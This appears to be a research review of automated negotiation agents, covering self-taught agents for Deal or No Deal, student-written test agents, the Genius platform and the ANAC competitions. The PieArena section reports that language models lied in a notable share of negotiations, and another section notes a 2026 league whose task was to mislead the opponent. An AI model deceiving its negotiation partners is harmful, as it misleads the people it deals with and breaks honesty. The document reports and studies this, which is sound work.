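Li, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search with Generative Models*, used no human records to train agents for Deal or No Deal, a game where two players divide a pool of five to seven items (books, hats and basketballs). The whole pool is worth 10 points to each player, but neither knows how the other values the individual items. They take turns proposing a split, up to ten times, and get nothing if they fail to agree.

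Training starts with a pool containing one simple strategy. The program learns a good reply to it and adds that reply to the pool, then repeats the process with a mixture of the strategies in the pool. During a game, the agent uses Bayes' rule to estimate which strategy its opponent is following and a neural network to estimate the opponent's hidden values. QOAgent did something similar with its three types, but researchers wrote those types by hand.

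The team also drew on the Nash bargaining solution, the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. A split of 6 and 6 points (product 36) beats a split of 9 and 3 (product 27), although the totals are equal. Two of the five agents chosen for the tests with people, the "cooperative" and "fair" agents, used this product to evaluate positions as they searched.

In 547 games, with people who earned money for each point, the results were as follows:

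| Agent | Agent's average | People's average against it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-taught, without search | 6.50 | 5.86 |
| Competitive 1 | 5.49 | 5.14 |
| Competitive 2 | 5.54 | 6.00 |
| Cooperative | 6.17 | 6.71 |
| Fair | 5.98 | 7.39 |

People playing each other averaged 6.93. By the standard applied to QOAgent, none of the five agents did better than a person in the same role, and only the self-taught agent scored close enough that the difference could be chance. The data support Li and colleagues' more modest claim that the fair agent and its human partner together do about as well as two people. The researchers picked the two competitive agents because they earned the most against other programs, but these agents earned the least against people. Lin and Kraus had left agents tested only against other programs out of their review because they feared that such success might not carry over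 to people.

Language models' training data already contains a great deal of human behavior. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people, language models and Bayesian agents in the same trading game. The Bayesian agents pushed for the largest gain and often rejected offers, people made concessions out of fairness, and the language models bargained cautiously and accepted most offers. Their total gains could still be similar. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026), a paper on methods for negotiation research, concludes from this study that similar outcomes can hide very different ways of reaching them.

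Trained human opponents are a harder test for a language model. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had business students at the end of a negotiation course bargain with GPT-5, a model that OpenAI released in 2025. The students completed 89 negotiations over the price of a property and 55 over a job offer with several issues. Before the job exercise, they received extra teaching on how to trade one issue for another. GPT-5 matched or exceeded the human baseline. In the price exercise, students always sold and the model always bought, so a scenario that favored buyers would inflate the model's results. In the job exercise, the researchers assigned the roles at random.

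Zhu and colleagues tested whether a language model still needs a separate opponent model like KBAgent's. They added software that makes the language model track what the other side seems to want and plan each round before it writes a message. In another job negotiation, each model bargained with a copy of itself, and pairs of students provided the comparison. The students captured 87 percent of the largest possible joint gain. With the added software, Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 80 to 90 percent, while GPT-5 went from 96 to 97, a difference that could be chance. The strongest models seem to work out the other side's interests well enough without the software, although those interests are unusually easy for a model to infer when its partner is a copy of itself.

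The study also measured how often the models lied. The lie rate was about 40 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, about 34 percent for GPT-5.2, and between single digits and the low double digits for xAI's models. As with PAL, a high score can come partly from deceiving the other side, so ranking by points alone would reward deception.

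## Testing negotiators with student-written agents and Genius

Every change to a negotiating agent requires a new test, and tests with people are slow. Someone who has already played knows the scenario and perhaps how the agent behaves, so the designer needs new people to test the next version. To compare ten settings of QOAgent's acceptance threshold, they would have to recruit ten groups.

In *Facilitating the Evaluation of Automated Negotiators Using Peer Designed Agents*, Lin, Kraus and colleagues (2010) tried a cheaper substitute for testing negotiators with people. Students programmed agents to negotiate in their place, and the group tested its own expert-designed negotiators against these peer-designed agents.

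### From written strategies to student agents

The idea comes from the strategy method in experimental economics, associated mainly with Reinhard Selten. The experimenter asks each player for a plan that covers every situation that could arise in a game, instead of watching them play. In the ultimatum game, the responder's plan can be a single number, the smallest share they would accept. In the job scenario, a reply may depend on every earlier offer, so there are too many cases to write out by hand, but even a short program can specify a reply for each one.

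The method assumes that people can describe their own strategies accurately if they have a good enough reason to try. Earlier evidence was mixed. In simple games, Chalamish, Sarne and Kraus found that people's programs captured their strategies well. In Colored Trails, the chip-trading game, Grosz, Kraus and others found that people were more helpful than the agents they designed, and scored higher as a result.

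The 2010 study involved more than 300 people and about 50 student agents. The student programmers had taken no course in game theory or decision theory. They received skeleton code that handled the messages and the rules, so they only had to write the strategy. The students themselves did not play against the expert-designed agents. KBAgent and QOAgent negotiated in the job and tobacco scenarios. PURB, the rule-based agent that adjusts to how helpful and reliable its partner is, played Colored Trails, where promises aren't binding.

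### How well the substitute worked

The substitute test replaces people with student-written agents but keeps the group's usual standard, which is whether a negotiator outscores others in the same role. It works if it leads to the same conclusion as the test with people.

| Negotiators | Employer | Job candidate | England | Zimbabwe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KBAgent against people | 472.8 | 482.7 | 620.5 | 181.8 |
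| QOAgent against people | 417.4 | 397.8 | 384.9 | 35.3 |
| People against people | 423.8 | 328.9 | 314.4 | −160.0 |
| KBAgent against student agents | 437.7 | 415.8 | 720.0 | −14.5 |
| QOAgent against student agents | 466.1 | 396.8 | 663.4 | −36.5 |
| Student agents against each other | 368.2 | 355.1 | 251.8 | −83.7 |

Each score is for the negotiator named first. KBAgent passed both tests in all four roles. QOAgent passed the student-agent test in all four but did slightly worse than people when playing the employer. The two tests therefore gave the same result in seven of eight cases.

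That is less impressive than it sounds, because both agents passed the student-agent test every time, even in the one case where an agent did worse than people. These results therefore don't show that the test can identify a weak agent. Colored Trails provides better evidence. When PURB needed its partner's chips but the partner didn't need PURB's, it averaged 35 points against student agents, which averaged 45 in that position among themselves. Against people it averaged 82, while people averaged 97. PURB thus failed both tests in that position, but it passed both in the other two. Over all eleven comparisons, the student-agent test correctly predicted the result against people ten times, while assuming that the expert-designed agent always wins would have been right nine times.

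Tests against student agents also ranked the two agents wrongly in the employer role. QOAgent scored 28 points more than KBAgent against student agents but 55 points less against people. In the other three roles, KBAgent scored higher against both. The abstract says the agents outperformed student agents "in the same situations" in which they outperformed people, but it omits the employer exception that the paper reports.

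Lin and colleagues claim only that an agent that outscores student agents will also outscore people, not that the margin will be similar. The margins in the two tests were very different. As England, QOAgent led by 412 points in the test with student agents and by 70 in the test with people. As Zimbabwe, KBAgent led by 69 points with student agents and by 342 with people. Lin and colleagues recommend testing with student agents before people, but write that people "cannot be kept completely out of the evaluation loop."

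The table is hard to judge statistically because Lin and colleagues print no sample size or standard deviation for the individual averages. They describe all their results as significant at the 5 percent level, which is hard to believe of QOAgent's six-point deficit as the employer.

They also compared how the agents behaved. They called an offer generous if it was worth more to the other side than the agent's previous offer, and selfish if it raised the agent's own utility and lowered the other side's. KBAgent made generous offers 88 percent of the time with both people and student agents. QOAgent's offers were generous 85 percent of the time with people and 71 percent with student agents, and selfish 11 percent of the time with people and 23 percent with student agents. The claim that the agents were equally generous to people and to student agents holds for KBAgent but not really for QOAgent.

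QOAgent's score as England is also puzzling because it averaged 565.1 against people in the 2008 experiment and only 384.9 here, while people in that role scored about the same both times (331.8 and 314.4). Its lead over people shrank from 233 points to 70, and Lin and colleagues do not explain why. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole drop in QOAgent's score. If individual scores have a standard deviation of about 200 points, as people's scores as England did in a later experiment, and each average covers some twenty negotiations, a gap of 180 would be rare. The participants may be part of the reason, since the 2010 group included graduate students and former students as well as undergraduates. QOAgent depends heavily on what people propose, so opponents who offered less would have lowered its score. That explanation is a guess, but the discrepancy is a reason not to read much into the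 exact size of any one result with people.

Student agents are available at any hour and aren't affected by fatigue or memory of earlier games, so a designer can test two versions of an agent against exactly the same opponents. But a designer who keeps adjusting an agent against the same fifty programs risks producing one that exploits those programs' quirks.

### Working with Genius

Agents written by different people can negotiate with each other only if they run on the same software. Researchers at Bar-Ilan and Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands built Genius for this purpose. The name stands for General Environment for Negotiation with Intelligent multi-purpose Usage Simulation. *GENIUS* (Lin, Kraus and colleagues, 2012) describes the system.

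A user starts by defining the issues and their possible values, or by loading a ready-made scenario. The collection had seven scenarios with three to ten issues each, and the largest allowed more than seven million agreements. The user then gives each side a preference profile, a set of weights and scores that Genius uses to calculate a utility between 0 and 1. Neither side can see the other's profile.

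Genius supplied six negotiating strategies, including QOAgent's and the concession-making strategy of Jonker's group. Someone writing a new agent has to program only how it responds to a proposal and how it makes one. A person can also negotiate, using a window that shows the offers and their points. The user then runs a single session or a tournament.

Afterwards, Genius plots every possible agreement by its utility to each side and marks the Pareto frontier, the set of all Pareto-optimal agreements. It also marks the agreement with the highest Nash product, which is the product of the two utilities. The four deals in the QOAgent example are worth 10, 8, 5 and 1 points to the agent and 1, 5, 8 and 10 to the person. All four are on the frontier, and the two middle ones have the highest Nash product, 40. A fifth deal, worth 4 points to the agent and 5 to the person, would have a product of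 only 20 and would lie inside the frontier, because the deal worth 5 and 8 is better for both.

The plot also shows the path of the offers, so a designer can spot moves that were meant as concessions but made the offer worse for the other side. The agents don't have access to the plot, since drawing the frontier requires both sides' profiles.

### Whether Genius improves agents

Lin and colleagues tested the analysis tools with 51 undergraduates. Each student first wrote an agent without the tools. The agent was supposed to work in any scenario, but the students saw only the job scenario as an example. Every agent then played every other, and itself, in both roles. The researchers next gave the students the tools and several days to revise their agents. The average score rose from 517 to 525 points for the employer and from 490 to 505 for the candidate. Both gains were significant but small.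 The students rated the tools' helpfulness at 4.06 on a scale of 1 to 7.

The revised agents did worse in the tobacco scenario, which the students hadn't seen. Only 32 percent of negotiations there ended in full agreement, half the rate in the job scenario.

A second experiment, with 14 graduate students, addressed this problem. The students also began with the job scenario, but before revising their agents they received the tobacco scenario as a second example, and half got logs of their agents' earlier negotiations. None had the analysis tools. Some students learned from the logs that their agents had bugs, or were so stubborn that talks kept breaking down.

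The most interesting results come from a third scenario, a project plan with 15,625 possible agreements, which no student saw before the end:

| Measure | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Job scenario, full agreements | 77.3% | 85% |
| Tobacco scenario, full agreements | 39.2% | 50.5% |
| Project scenario, full agreements | 66.5% | 76.8% |
| Project scenario, average for one side ("Bob") | 11,357 | 13,348 |
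| Project scenario, average for the other ("Alice") | 10,655 | 12,113 |

All of these changes are significant except Alice's. The revised agents also did better in a scenario their authors had not prepared for, which suggests that a second example makes agents more general.

Neither experiment had a control group that revised its agents without the new material, so some of the gain may come from having a second try. Lin and colleagues don't report a comparison of the students who received logs with those who didn't, which would have helped. The scores also depend on the opponents, and since everybody's agents changed at once, an agent might score higher only because the others had become more likely to settle.

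The larger gap is that none of these agents negotiated with a person. Lin and colleagues noticed that some students had exploited the fact that their agents would face only other programs, but the researchers left tests with people for later. So the experiments support Genius only as a tool for building agents that negotiate with other agents.

Writing an agent may also teach its author something. Lin and colleagues had 269 people negotiate against QOAgent. Some had no preparation, while others had first bargained with another person, bargained with KBAgent or programmed an agent. Practice with KBAgent raised the average score from 432 to 469 for employers, from 321 to 433 for candidates and from −320 to −45 for Zimbabwe, all significant gains, while England's average fell from 335 to 301, which could be chance. Programming an agent raised the average in all three roles where the researchers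 tried it, and practice with a person raised it in all four, but in both cases only the candidates' gain was significant. Most differences between the three methods could also be chance, though Zimbabwe looks like an exception, because those who had practised with KBAgent averaged 224 points more than those who had practised with a person. In a separate three-player game about where to put a lemonade stand, students averaged 238 points after practising with two agents and 234 with no practice, not a significant difference. Everyone who practised did so in the same scenario or game as the final test, so the results don't show whether they had become better negotiators in general.

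### The negotiation competitions

In May 2010 the Genius team organized the first Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC). Seven teams from five universities submitted agents, which negotiated in three scenarios: a sale of bicycle parts with 180 possible agreements, the tobacco scenario with 576, and two friends planning a holiday, with 188,160.

The winner, Agent K from the Nagoya Institute of Technology in Japan, came first in the holiday scenario and second in the other two. Most of its rivals struggled with the holiday scenario because they could not go through every possible agreement in time, a weakness QOAgent shares. After the competition, the organizers added all the agents and scenarios to Genius so that later designers could test their work against them.

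QOAgent and KBAgent rely on opponent models, which estimate what the other side wants or will do. The early results seem to count against such models. Baarslag and colleagues, in *Measuring the Performance of Online Opponent Models in Automated Bilateral Negotiation*, note that the top three agents in both 2010 and 2011 had no opponent model and still beat agents that did. A poor model can be worse than none, and building one uses up negotiating time when the deadline is in real time. But these agents faced only other programs and had to learn about each opponent during the talks, whereas KBAgent does most of its learning beforehand.

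The competition has run every year since, and by 2026 it had three leagues: one for agents that bargain with other agents, one that simulated a supply chain, and one for agents that bargain with people. The task in the first league that year was to mislead the opponent (Baarslag, 2026, *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition at IJCAI 2026*).

### Agents against people in 2025 and 2026

Until 2022, the league with human opponents ran on a Java program called IAGO. The organizers revived the league in 2025 with a pilot at IJCAI, a large AI conference held that year in Montreal. They used a new web page called HANI (Human Agent Negotiation Interface), which works with NegMAS, a Python library for automated negotiation.

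According to ANAC's *Human-Agent Negotiation League Briefing*, HANI shows players their own weights and scores, what they get if the talks fail, and the points each offer would bring them. It can also list every possible deal within a chosen range of points and chart which values the agent has offered most often. These features make it harder to misjudge an offer, so an agent should gain less from people's arithmetic mistakes than QOAgent could.

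The contestants in the pilot were people, each negotiating with an agent. The agent made the first offer, the two sides took turns, and the talks failed if they reached no agreement within five minutes or 100 offers. According to ANAC's *HAN 2025 Pilot* (2025), 27 people completed 1,452 negotiations about groceries, survival on an island or a simple trade, and between 40 and 49 percent ended in agreement. That is well below the rates in the group's own experiments, probably in large part because of the scoring. Only a player's best three results in each kind of scenario counted once they had played more than four, so it made sense to turn down an ordinary deal and try again. The two winners had played 177 and 203 times. We can therefore learn little from the pilot about how an agent would do against someone who has only one chance.

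In 2026 the agents competed under the rules in ANAC's *Call for Submissions*. An agent and a person took turns making offers and could add free text to explain or persuade. The agents first negotiated with language models given different personalities to stand in for people. The organizers then chose some of the agents to negotiate with people recruited online, ranked those agents by the utility they earned, and used a questionnaire to ask the people what they thought of them.

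Entrants could write an ordinary program, use a language model or combine the two. ANAC's *HAN 2026 Tutorial* required entrants who used a language model to use the same small one, a four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. This makes the contest fairer, but it also means the contest doesn't test the strongest models. Older methods are still in use. One sample agent accepts an offer if it is better than the one the agent would propose next, which is essentially the first step of QOAgent's acceptance rule. Entrants could also practise against agents written for Genius.

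Nineteen agents qualified to run in the official competition. According to ANAC's *Human-Agent Negotiation* (2026), the organizers announced winners in August for both the agents' own gains and people's opinions of them.

The language models in the first round served as a cheap test before the agents negotiated with people, the role Lin and colleagues had proposed for student agents. The call describes these simulated negotiators as "verified" but does not specify how closely their results match those from tests with people. This matters more in a knockout than in a research study because an agent that fails the first round is never tested with people. If Lin and colleagues had tested only the better of their two agents with people, the student agents' scores in the employer role would have eliminated KBAgent, which did better with people.

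Other contests also mix people and programs. The *GLEE Competition at IAB@NeurIPS 2026* has agents bargain and persuade live, in ordinary language, against both people and other agents. ANAC (2026) has announced a 2027 league in which an agent and a person negotiate as a team against a third party.
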